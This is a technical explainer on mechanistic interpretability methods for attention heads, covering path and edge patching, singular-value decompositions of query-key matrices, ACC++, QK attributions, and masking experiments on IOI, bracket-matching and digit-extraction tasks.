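The procedure also suppresses some interactions that occur in the unedited model. When the receivers are the queries of all three name movers, the saved query of 10.0 comes from a run in which 9.6 and 9.9 were frozen. In the fourth run, this saved query replaces the one 10.0 would have formed, so 10.0's attention can't respond to the changed outputs of 9.6 and 9.9. Wang and colleagues used ordinary activation patching for their experiment on the position and identity signals because they knew that later name movers and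 negative name movers depend on earlier ones.

### Edges and single paths

Path patching needs several runs for each connection, and a researcher searching for an unknown circuit has many connections to test. Counting the embedding, heads, MLPs and unembedding as components, GPT-2 small has 11,611 direct connections between them, or 32,491 if the query, key and value of each head count separately. An edge is one of these connections, and edge patching replaces the contribution of one earlier component $u$ to the input of one later component $v$:

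$$x_v' = x_v + (z_u^{\text{donor}} - z_u)$$

where $x_v$ is the input to $v$ and $z_u$ is the output of $u$. Then $v$ computes a new output and the rest of the model responds to it. The MLPs between $u$ and $v$ don't take part, because each has edges of its own. Edge patching therefore corresponds to path patching with the intervening MLPs frozen, and the same pair of heads can score differently under the two methods.

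Even this is slow for thousands of edges, so many researchers estimate each edge's effect by multiplying the change in $z_u$ by the gradient of the output with respect to the input of $v$. For edges between positions, Haklay and colleagues first compute the head's new output exactly, to avoid approximating the softmax, and use the gradient only for the computation after the head.

They also found that an edge's position matters. Researchers often add an edge's scores over all positions, which lets a large positive score at one position cancel a large negative score at another. In the IOI task, they ranked edges by sums that allowed this cancellation and by sums that didn't. The top 1% differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between subsets of the data ranked the same way.

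An edge still belongs to many paths. If the researcher patches the edge from 8.10 to 9.9, the new output of 9.9 can affect the logits both directly and through negative name mover 10.7. If the direct effect lowered the logit difference by 3 and 10.7 restored 1, the edge would score −2. Many paths also lead into the sender, because the donor output of 8.10 reflects every difference between the two prompts that reached that head.

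Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, separate these contributions with a method called Isolating Path Effects. It follows one complete path from the embedding to the logits and passes on only the change that travels along that path. For a path that runs through components $a$, $b$ and $c$, the changes are

$$\Delta_a = f_a(x_a') - f_a(x_a), \qquad \Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b), \qquad \Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

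where $f$ is what each component computes, $x$ is its input in the base run and $x_a'$ is the donor input at the start of the path. The method adds $\Delta_c$ to the final state of the stream and computes the logits from the result. No other component sees $\Delta_a$ or $\Delta_b$. In the example above, the path from 9.9 straight to the logits would score −3, and the path through 10.7 would score +1. Path scores don't always add up to the edge's score. If a later MLP reads both 9.9 and 10.7, its response to the two changes together can differ from the sum of its responses to each.

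Why this isolates a path is easiest to see in a small network. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and write its output with a separate copy of the input for each path:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four copies are equal, this is the original network. Changing only $x_3$ changes the path through both layers and leaves the other three unchanged. The same construction works for any set of paths, so it can also express a whole circuit as a formal hypothesis. The successive changes in Isolating Path Effects give the same result for a single path without duplicating the network.

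The drawback is the number of paths. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of the twelve heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and about $10^{17}$ paths in all, even without distinguishing token positions or a head's three inputs. Brunello and colleagues therefore search backwards from the logits and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. In the IOI task, their search recovered 97.5% of the components in the published circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. On a public benchmark, where a higher circuit score is better, their method scored 2.24 on GPT-2 small, close to the 2.30 of edge patching. On Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, it scored 0.35 against 1.21. They suspect the search covered too few paths in the larger model. The benchmark accepts scores only for edges, so they had to sum the scores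 of the paths through each edge. The comparison therefore tests how well the method finds edges, and is weaker evidence about whether the individual path scores are right.

### What later layers receive after a route edit

An edit to one route still changes the input to later components. Replacing the query of head 9.9 leaves the residual stream entering layer 9 and the outputs of the layer's other heads unchanged. But head 9.9 now attends to a different name and writes a different vector to the residual stream, where the layer 9 MLP and all later components can read it.

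This later change is a consequence of the route under study, whereas an off-target effect, such as one through the value map of 9.9 or the query of a neighbouring head, doesn't depend on where 9.9 attends. The query edit can change the output only by changing the attention of 9.9, so holding that attention at its base-run weights would remove the entire effect. If the researcher replaced the state at END instead, holding the attention of 9.9 fixed would remove only part of the resulting effect.

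How much of an edit's downstream effect to include depends on the claim being tested. To test whether the attention of 9.9 affects the model's answer, the researcher should let the later layers respond freely, as they do in the last run of path patching. To test whether 9.9 affects the answer by writing a name directly to the logits, the researcher should also freeze the components after 9.9. Otherwise the result will include the responses of the backup and negative name movers.

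The altered output can still be an unusual input for the later layers. In an ordinary run, when the signal at END is against John, 9.9 copies Mary. After the query edit, the stream still contains the signal against John, but 9.9 has copied John. Neither the base prompt nor the donor prompt produces this combination, so part of the measured effect may be a reaction to the mismatch. A residual edit at END, made before layer 9, would have changed the signal and the copied name together. Confining an edit to one route makes the cause of the effect clearer but can make the resulting state less natural.

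### When several heads share keys

In GPT-2, every head has its own query, key and value maps, so editing one head's keys affects no other head. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, mainly to save memory when generating text. Wessel (2026) studied three such models in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B each have 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values per layer, and Gemma 2-2B has 8 query heads and 4 sets.

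For query head $n$ in group $g$, the score is

$$s_{ij}^{(n)} = \frac{q_i^{(n)} \cdot k_j^{(g)}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In a model with four query heads per group, replacing one head's query affects only that head, but replacing the key $k_j^{(g)}$ changes the scores of all four. A key edit meant for one head therefore has off-target effects through the other three, although the residual stream hasn't changed.

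A researcher can confine a key edit to one head by recomputing that head's scores with the new key and leaving the stored key in place for the other heads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* does this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which also has four query heads per group. Its key patches recompute one head's image scores using that head's own query and the donor's keys, and leave its text scores unchanged. Its value patches are also confined to one head, because they add the weighted difference between new and old values directly to that head's output.

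Wessel patches each query head's output just before the output matrix, where the heads are separate again. This confines the edit to one head but does not separate the effect of its attention from the effect of the content it copies. Her experiments use the TransformerLens library, which makes a separate copy of the key and value weights for every query head so that researchers can address each head individually, as in GPT-2.

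These separate keys exist only in the experiment. In the original model, any change to the stream that alters the shared key alters it for every head in the group. Editing the key for only one head shows how that head uses the information, but it leaves that head and the rest of its group reading different keys for the same token. To test the effect of changing the information itself, the researcher should edit the shared key and attribute the result to the whole group.

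### Editing weights instead of states

All the edits so far change a state during one run and leave the model itself unchanged. Editing a weight matrix changes how a component processes every prompt. With both kinds of edit, where the researcher makes the change determines which readers it affects.

| | One reader | All later readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen prompts and positions | Edit the input to the query map of 9.9 | Edit the residual stream or the output of 8.10 |
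| Every prompt and position | Edit $W_Q$ of 9.9 | Edit $W_O$ of 8.10 |

Consider a direction $u$ of length 1 in the normalised stream that 9.9 uses to decide where to attend. The researcher can make the head blind to it by changing its query matrix to

$$W_Q' = W_Q\,(I - uu^{\top})$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying this matrix by $h$ gives the same query as removing the component along $u$ from $h$ and then applying the original $W_Q$. The weight edit is thus equivalent to a route edit at every position of every prompt. It leaves the stream that enters layer 9 as it was, and any other head that reads $u$ continues to do so.

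Removing the same direction from the output matrix of S-inhibition head 8.10 gives

$$W_O' = (I - uu^{\top})\,W_O$$

Now 8.10 can't write along $u$, which changes the input to every reader that depended on this part of its output. But the information may still reach 9.9, because the embedding, the MLPs and the other heads can also write along $u$. To clear the direction from the stream at layer 9, the researcher would have to apply the same projection to everything that writes to the stream before that layer, which would amount to a residual ablation on all inputs.

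A weight edit restricted to one reader can still affect several behaviours. On the IOI prompts, a change to the $W_Q$ of a name mover can match an activation edit exactly, but the same head may serve other tasks. Merullo and colleagues compared the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium with the circuit for a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one. They counted 25 of 32 heads as common to both circuits, including most of the heads that copy the answer. Editing the query matrix of one of these heads to change how the model picks a name could also change how it picks a colour.

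## Finding the directions an attention head reads

To edit only part of a head's query or key input, a researcher needs to know which directions of the residual stream affect where the head attends. Before division by $\sqrt{d}$, the attention score is $h_i^{\top}\,\Omega\,h_j$, with $\Omega = W_Q^{\top} W_K$. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. In GPT-2 small, $\Omega$ is a $768 \times 768$ matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because queries and keys have only 64 entries.

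### Paired query and key directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes $\Omega$ as a sum of 64 simple terms:

$$\Omega = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad \sqrt{d}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot h_i)(v_k \cdot h_j)$$

The directions $u_k$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the directions $v_k$. The weights $\sigma_k$, called singular values, are never negative. Each term pairs a query-side direction $u_k$ with a key-side direction $v_k$ and contributes to the score only if the attending position has a component along $u_k$ and the attended position has one along $v_k$.

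Suppose a name mover has just two such pairs and attends from END to two positions, IO and S1. The state at END has a component of 2 along $u_1$ and 1 along $u_2$.

| Pair | Singular value | Component at END | Component at IO | Component at S1 | Added to IO score | Added to S1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 12 | −6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The scores are 14 and −4 before the division by 8, which gives IO an attention weight of 0.90. Removing the component along $u_1$ from the query input changes both scores to 2 and both weights to 0.5. Removing the component along $u_2$ lowers both scores by 2, so the weights don't change.

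Every matrix has an SVD, so the fact that these directions exist doesn't show that they correspond to anything the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when they do. They trained a toy model that stored 20 features as directions in a 10-dimensional space, with one attention head that had to attend whenever the query token contained one chosen feature and the key token contained another. After training, $\Omega$ had a single large singular value, and the corresponding $u$ and $v$ lay along the two chosen features. In a larger version with 20 such feature pairs, all the pairs aligned with singular vectors.

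Franco and colleagues also prove that, for one feature pair, the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly over all directions. Otherwise the singular vectors tilt away from the features by an amount that depends on how the features overlap. Several features can align at once only if they are nearly perpendicular, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other. In the toy model, training made the features that the head needed perpendicular to the rest. But the toy model had only one head, while a real model has many heads that read the same stream and may need different sets of features to be perpendicular.

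### Sparse Attention Decomposition

The SVD alone still leaves all 64 pairs to consider. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, chose among them separately for each prompt, head and pair of tokens. They computed what each of the 64 pairs added to the score, set aside the largest group whose sum was zero or less, and kept the rest. For example, if the contributions were 12, 7, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the method would set aside the last four, which sum to −1, because including the 7 would bring the sum to 6. It would keep the 12 and the 7, whose total of 19 is close to the full score of 18.

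On 256 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, this rule usually kept 20 pairs or fewer, and often two or three. It also kept few pairs on 256 passages of unrelated text. The pairs it kept depended on the head's function. S-inhibition head 8.6 reused about six pairs across prompts. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, relied mainly on one. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, which makes sense for a head that checks whether two tokens are identical. When these heads were not attending strongly to any one position, a completely different small set of pairs accounted for their scores.

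With the pairs selected, Franco and Crovella could ask which earlier heads had written along them. If $o$ is an earlier head's output at the attending position and $S$ is the set of selected pairs, its contribution is

$$c = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k \cdot o$$

On the key side, $v_k$ replaces $u_k$. The square root divides each singular value equally between the two sides. The trace started from the three name movers. At each step, it kept the smallest group of earlier heads whose contributions reached 70% of the total, then continued from each of those heads that put more than half its attention on a single position. It needed one run of the model per prompt and no donor prompts.

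When the trace used all 64 pairs, many earlier heads appeared to contribute to the name movers at END, and the S-inhibition heads did not stand out. When it used only the selected pairs, head 8.6 stood out as a source for both 9.9 and 10.0, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also became visible as sources for 9.9.

The most frequent connections in the trace linked 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 published circuit heads that a trace from the name movers could reach. The other ten could be errors or parts of the mechanism that earlier work missed. Overlap with the published circuit can't distinguish these possibilities, so edits are better evidence. The trace also showed that head 2.8, which is not in the published circuit, attends to the sentence's verb and feeds head 8.6. Ablating head 2.8's outgoing connections changed the model's performance.

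### Local and global edits to the same signal

Franco and Crovella tested each connection by editing the signal it carries. They define this signal as the part of the earlier head's output $o$ that lies in the later head's selected directions, so $\Delta = P\,o$, where $P$ is the projection onto those directions. They ablated a connection by subtracting $\Delta$ and boosted it by adding $\Delta$ a second time.

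They made each edit in two places. A global edit changes the earlier head's output, so every later reader receives it. A local edit changes only the input to the chosen later head. For the connection from 8.6 to name mover 9.6 at END, the global edit directly reaches the layer 8 MLP and the 112 readers that an edit just before layer 9 would reach, while the local edit directly reaches only head 9.6.

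The table shows what ablation did for connections into two name movers, where the comparison is clearest.

| Connections into | Edit | Attention score of the later head | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6, at END | Local | Falls | Rises, in proportion to the fall in score |
| 9.6, at END | Global | Falls | Falls |
| 10.0, at IO | Local | Falls | Generally falls, in proportion to the fall in score |
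| 10.0, at IO | Global | Falls | Generally falls, but not in proportion |

For head 9.6, the two edits removed the same signal and lowered the same attention score, but they moved the logit difference in opposite directions. Boosting the signal locally also made the model worse at the task, the reverse of the expected effect. If the effects on different readers roughly add, the other readers must have lowered the logit difference under the global ablation by more than 9.6 raised it. A researcher who ran only the global ablation would see 9.6's attention and the model's performance fall together, and would probably conclude that the drop in attention caused the drop in performance.

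It is unclear why the local ablation helps. Franco and Crovella suggest that head 9.6 may play a different role from the other name movers, but they leave the question open. Their local edit lets everything after 9.6 respond, so the increase could come from what 9.6 itself writes or from how later heads respond, such as the negative name movers. Freezing the heads in layers 10 and 11 would help distinguish these explanations.

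The results for 10.0 are less striking but fit the same account. When only 10.0 received the edit, the damage to the answer tracked the loss of attention, as expected if that attention is the route. When all later readers received it, the damage no longer tracked the loss of attention. In some other comparisons, the global edit had the larger effect, presumably because several connections share the signal. In others, the local edit had the larger effect, presumably because components between the two heads altered the signal after the global edit.

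A local edit changes only one head, but it can affect more than that head's QK route. Franco and Crovella define the edit as a change to the head's whole input at the chosen token, which the value map also reads. This matters little at END, because the traced heads put more than half their attention on another position. It could matter more at IO, the position the name mover copies from. The local result for 10.0 at IO may therefore include some change in what the head copies.

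After a local edit, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was generally above 0.999, and the vector's length typically changed by less than 1%. Changes this small are unlikely to have caused the effects through general disruption of the stream. But the evidence comes from one task in one small model, so it shows that the two kinds of edit can disagree in sign but not how often they do.

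### Accounting for softmax

Sparse Attention Decomposition selects directions by their effect on one score, but attention depends on how that score compares with the others. In the two-pair example, the method would keep both pairs, because both add to the score for IO. Yet pair 2 adds the same amount to the score for S1, so it has no influence on where the head attends. The method also discards negative contributions, which Franco and Crovella found important in determining when a head does not attend to a position.

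Their next method, attention-causal communication (ACC), addressed the competition between positions. Franco and Crovella's conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines relative attention as the score for one position minus the average score for the others. Pair 1 then counts for $12 - (-6) = 18$ and pair 2 for $2 - 2 = 0$, as it should. Relative attention is linear, so it is easy to divide among directions and components. But it weights all competing positions equally, while softmax gives more weight to those with high scores.

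Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replaced this approximation with the attention weight itself in a new method called ACC++. Each candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one singular direction. These components include MLPs and the embedding as well as heads. If head 8.6 wrote 1.5 along $u_1$ at END and head 7.9 wrote the remaining 0.5, these would be two candidates. ACC had chosen directions and components separately, so it included combinations that had little effect.

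To rank the candidates, ACC++ scales all the scores up from zero to their actual values and adds up each candidate's influence along the way, a technique called integrated gradients. If candidate $r$ adds $c_{r,m}$ to the score for position $m$, its credit for the attention on position $j$ is

$$\text{credit}_r = \int_0^1 A_j(t)\,\Big(c_{r,j} - \sum_m A_m(t)\,c_{r,m}\Big)\,dt$$

where $A(t)$ holds the attention weights when every score is multiplied by $t$. The bracket compares what the candidate adds at $j$ with the weighted average of what it adds everywhere. A candidate that adds the same amount to every score gets no credit.

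ACC++ then removes candidates in descending order of credit until the attention weight on $j$ falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates become the explanation. The threshold is a constant between 1.5 and 2.5, divided by the number of positions the head can attend to. The main IOI experiments use 2.5, so at the fifteenth token the weight would have to fall below 0.17. On the key side, removing a candidate means removing what the component writes along $v_k$ at every position the head can attend to, because the keys at all those positions affect the weight on $j$.

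ACC++ also works with models that build position into attention differently from GPT-2. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. This would normally require a different $\Omega$ for every distance between tokens. Franco and colleagues first apply an equivalent transformation to the residual vectors, so each head needs only one $\Omega$. As a result, the same singular direction corresponds to a different direction of the original stream at each position, which matters when editing the stream.

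The resulting graphs are much smaller than those from ACC. On the IOI task, the averages per prompt were:

| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most of the signals used a single pair of directions. Agreement with published circuits stayed comparable to that of ACC, so the method does not seem to produce smaller graphs by dropping the known parts. Ablating or boosting the selected signals changed IOI performance substantially, while the same edits to random signals had much weaker effects. However, the test that builds the graph only checks whether removing signals would stop one head from attending to one position, and a head's attention can change without changing the answer.

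Franco and colleagues also found that the signals depend on the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two distinct groups, depending on whether the indirect object came before or after the subject. Name mover 9.9 was in both groups, but the signals that reached it at the same token pointed in partly opposite directions. When the indirect object came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 matched this mark. That mechanism can't pick out a name that comes first, and when the indirect object came first, 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A direction that controls 9.9 for one order of names may therefore be the wrong one to edit for the other.

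Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short label for each signal. They counted a signal as interpretable if a language-model judge accepted its label significantly more often on text where the signal was strong than on random text. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2-2B. The method can identify an MLP as the source of a signal, but not what caused the MLP to write it.

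### Scores as sums over feature pairs

Singular directions belong to one head. Another way to break up a score starts from features of the stream itself. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a state as a sum of a few active features from a large learned set. If feature $p$ has strength $f_p$ and direction $w_p$, the state is

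$$h_i = \sum_p f_p^{(i)} w_p + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is a constant and $e_i$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Substituting this into the bilinear form gives

$$h_i^{\top}\Omega\, h_j = \sum_{p,q} f_p^{(i)} f_q^{(j)}\; w_p^{\top}\Omega\, w_q + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } e$$

Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. The SVD pairs each query direction with only one key direction, whereas in QK attributions any query feature can interact with any key feature. With 50 active features at each position, there would be 2,500 terms to rank.

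Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model than those in the SVD experiments. After the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The attributions showed that the heads carrying "Sally" forward responded to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles specifically. To test this, they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only from the QK computation of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The feature remained in the residual stream and in the heads' values, so the result is evidence about the QK route specifically.

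They had to edit roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer starts attending to it. The attributions for the edited heads did not account for how the other heads responded.

QK attributions also have gaps. They explain scores at every position, but the researcher still has to look by hand for features that matter because they lower attention elsewhere. Rotary position embeddings add positional information that isn't in the stream's features. The terms that contain $e$ have no interpretation, and on a multiple-choice question such errors prevented Kamath and colleagues from finding out how the model had identified the correct option. The SVD's 64 terms add up to the whole score, but its directions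 may be harder to interpret.

### Other readers of the same directions

The autoencoder's features don't belong to a particular head, so we can easily see when several heads use the same one. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one group of heads that detect a match and another that detect a mismatch. The interaction between the "yellow" and "banana" features raised the first group's scores and lowered the second's. Weakening "yellow" in the stream would affect both groups, along with any value map or MLP that reads that feature.

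The SVD methods also show signs of signals shared between heads. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, reported a surprising degree of coordination across attention heads. But a list of the directions that head 9.9 reads doesn't show which other heads use them or why.

The other uses aren't limited to attention scores either. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits attention weights into small parts and records which of them matter at the same time. In a small model, two parts of the key weights in one layer most often mattered together with the same four parts of the value weights, though their relationships with the remaining value parts differed. This correlation doesn't prove that the key and value parts read the same direction, but it makes it risky to assume that what the QK route reads is irrelevant to the OV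 route.

A researcher can look for other readers in the weights. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) first located subspaces that affected the model's answers, then measured how strongly every head in every layer could read them. If the columns of $B$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the measure for head $n$ is the size of

$$W_Q^{(n)} B$$

with the value matrix in place of the query matrix for the OV route. For the subspace that guided attention to the answer, the strongest query readers were heads in later layers. The value maps of later heads likewise aligned with the subspace that held the answer itself.

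A result of zero rules out a head, because the subspace then lies in the kernel of that head's matrix. A large value is harder to interpret, because a query map may respond strongly to $u_1$ while the attention stays the same. This can happen when none of the available keys has a matching component or when the change raises every score equally. The measure must also cover MLPs and the unembedding to support conclusions about the whole model.

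If the researcher removes $u_1$ from the residual stream at END, the SVD of head 9.9's weights gives the exact change in its attention scores, but those weights don't show which other components read $u_1$.

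## Experiments that edit the same information in different places

Researchers edit the same information in several places and compare the results to find out whether a model depends on the directions a head can read, and whether other components use them too. The results often differ, but sometimes the cause is the timing of an edit or the choice of measurement.

### Blocking an attention connection

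Sharma and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which every closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opener. The model therefore needs the type of that opener, which may be many tokens back. Each model has two layers, numbered 0 and 1, with one head per layer. In four models trained on 20 to 40 bracket types, the layer 1 head put more than 98% of its attention on the matching opener.

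Masking this one connection lowered accuracy on brackets at least ten positions from their openers by 96.7 percentage points on average. That left accuracy at 2 to 5%, about what a model would get by guessing among the bracket types. Masking a random connection lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

A random connection is a weak control because it carries almost no attention. Masking the opener also shifts its weight to positions that normally get very little attention from the head, increasing their attention at least fiftyfold. Some of the damage could come from this unusual mix of positions. But without the opener's type the model can do no better than chance, so the missing information is enough to explain the result.

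Masking the wrong layer can miss the connection. In another model, the layer 0 head did the matching. Sharma and colleagues also trained the same architecture to make a verb agree with its subject in template sentences. Masking the connection from verb to subject in layer 1 reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, layer 0 carried part of the information, and accuracy collapsed only when they masked both layers.

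Deeper models may read the same token in many layers. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to extract one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. The models were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of $N$ and $B$ that they hadn't seen in training. They write each answer as two decimal digits, each from its own output position. Darade and Thorat blocked attention from these two positions to the token containing $D$, in different ranges of layers.

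| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| All ten | 32.06% |

With layers 2 to 9 blocked, the models could read $D$ only in the first two layers, but accuracy was still 91%. With the first two layers blocked instead, accuracy was 73%. The two sets of layers partly duplicate each other, so blocking only one understates how much the answer depends on the connection.

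Masks can also test what a single head uses in a much larger model. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) had Qwen3-14B assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, with all 5,651 candidate codes listed in the prompt. The model reasons in text and writes each code one token at a time, so each choice falls on a single token. Saha Roy measured a head's effect by ablating it and recording how much the model's preference for the chosen token dropped.

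Head 30.11 matters when the model chooses between similar codes. It then puts a third of its attention on earlier mentions of the similar code, compared with 2% for random heads. Blocking its attention to those mentions removed all of its effect. Head 28.21 attends to the part of the candidate list the model is choosing from, and blocking its attention there removed 70% of its effect. Blocking attention to matched sets of other positions removed none.

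These percentages refer to the head's own effect, which is a small part of the whole decision. Ablating 30.11 lowered the model's preference by 0.28 nats on average, and ablating 39.12 lowered it by 0.64. The eight highest-ranked heads together accounted for 63% of the preference. Masking a position removes its value along with its attention weight, so the test shows which text the head's effect depends on but can't separate how the head finds that text from what it copies.

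Saha Roy also edited the same information at its source by changing the earlier mention in the model's written reasoning. This also weakened the preference, but the effect did not detectably differ between substituting filler text and substituting another code. Every later component can read the changed text, so the drop may reflect general disruption. The mask shows that head 30.11 depends on the earlier mention, but neither edit shows that the model compares the new code with the specific earlier code.

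### Removing directions from the stream or from queries and keys

Masking shows that the bracket models need the opener, but it doesn't show how they find it. They might use distance, which here means the number of steps between two brackets in the nesting tree. Sharma and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover this distance from the residual stream, then removed the probe's directions from the stream. For comparison, they removed random subspaces of the same size. The table gives the loss of accuracy in a model with a 64-entry stream.

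| Dimensions removed | Distance directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Sharma and colleagues also mapped the distance directions into the head's queries and keys, removed the resulting components there, and recomputed the attention. Attention to the matching opener fell by 0.778 for 8 dimensions, 0.816 for 16 and 0.890 for 32. Removing the components from only the queries or only the keys also caused large drops. They conclude that the model's behaviour doesn't require these directions in the residual stream, although the attention head probably uses them.

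This combination is puzzling because queries and keys are computed from the stream. If the directions had been missing from the stream before layer 1, the queries and keys would have lacked them too. The harmless stream edit and the severely harmful query-key edit therefore can't both be removing the same information.

The most likely explanation is that the edit came too late to affect attention. Sharma and colleagues fitted the probe to the output of the final block, and their description implies that they removed the directions there too. By that point the layer 1 head has already found the opening bracket, and only the unembedding still reads the stream. The small loss of accuracy would then show that the unembedding does not use the distance directions, but it would not be evidence about attention. This would also explain why removing random directions reduced accuracy more, since a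 random subspace is likely to overlap with the directions that the unembedding uses to identify the bracket type.

The two edits also differ mathematically. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the distance subspace, and let the columns of $B$ do the same for the span of $W_Q U$, which is where the query map sends that subspace. Split the state into its part inside the subspace and the rest, $h = UU^{\top}h + h_{\perp}$. Removing the subspace from the stream and removing its image from the query give

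$$q_{\text{stream}} = W_Q (I - UU^{\top})h = W_Q h_{\perp}$$

$$q_{\text{query}} = (I - BB^{\top})W_Q h = (I - BB^{\top})\,W_Q h_{\perp}$$

The second line holds because everything that $W_Q$ produces from the distance subspace lies in the span of $B$, so the projection deletes it. The query edit therefore does what the stream edit does, and also deletes any other content that $W_Q$ maps into the span of $B$.

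For example, suppose the stream has two entries, $h = (1, 3)$, and the query map outputs their sum followed by the second entry, so the query is $(4, 3)$. Removing the first entry from the stream changes the query to $(3, 3)$. The query map sends the first entry's direction to $(1, 0)$, and removing the component along $(1, 0)$ from the original query gives $(0, 3)$. If a position's key is $(2, 0)$, its score before scaling falls from 8 to 6 under the stream edit and from 8 to 0 under the query edit. The stream's second entry, which the stream edit leaves unchanged, accounts for 6 of the 8 points lost under the query edit.

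A query in the bracket model has 64 entries, so removing 32 dimensions deletes half the space available to each query and key, whatever those dimensions encode. Sharma and colleagues report no random control for this edit. One would be especially useful because removing eight random dimensions from the stream reduced accuracy by almost half.

The outcomes aren't comparable either, because one experiment measured accuracy and the other measured attention. If attention to the opener starts at 0.98 and falls by 0.778, about 0.2 is left. Evenly spread attention would give each position between 0.01 and 0.02, so the opener could still have the largest weight in the row, and the model might still close the bracket correctly.

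The subspace may also contain little distance information. The probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances and were less accurate than predicting the average distance every time. Because the subspace is poorly identified, the null result from removing it is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use distance.

A fair comparison would remove $U$ just before layer 1, once from the whole stream and once only from the inputs to the query and key maps. It would measure both attention and accuracy after each edit, and repeat each edit with random subspaces. Any difference between the two edits would then come from the readers outside the QK route. The figures of near zero and 0.78 to 0.89 don't show that the stream edit and the route edit have different effects.

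### Replacing keys and values on one route

The digit-extraction models provide a clearer case of information that a state contains but the model doesn't use for its answer. The formula suggests a calculation in stages, first $B^D$, then $N/B^D$, then rounding down and taking the remainder. At the token containing $D$, Darade and Thorat's linear probes recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly from the state after layer 0 and explained 96% of the variance in $N/B^D$ from the state after layer 2. A linear model given $N$, $B$ and $D$ directly explained only 25% of the variance in $B^D$ and 50% in $N/B^D$.

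Probes could decode the early quantities substantially even from untrained networks with the same architecture, in some cases nearly as well as from trained ones. A probe can succeed because random layers happen to mix the inputs in a way that makes these quantities decodable. So although the token appears to compute the quotient and the output positions appear to read it, probe success alone doesn't establish this.

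To test what the output positions receive, Darade and Thorat ran the model on a base prompt and replaced the keys and values of the $D$ token with those from a donor prompt. They made the replacement in every layer, but only for attention from the output positions, and left the residual stream at the $D$ token unchanged. Each donor differed from the base in one of the three inputs and had a different answer.

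When the donor differed in $N$ or in $B$, the models gave the base answer every time. When it differed in $D$, they gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases and never the base answer. If the output positions had been reading the quotient from this token, changing $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer too. The null results are informative because the probes had shown that the token's state depends on $N$ and $B$, so the donor states did differ.

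Patching only layer 1 produced the donor's answer in 68% of cases and the base answer in 25%, with large differences between the three networks. This is consistent with the masking results, since later layers still supplied the base value of $D$.

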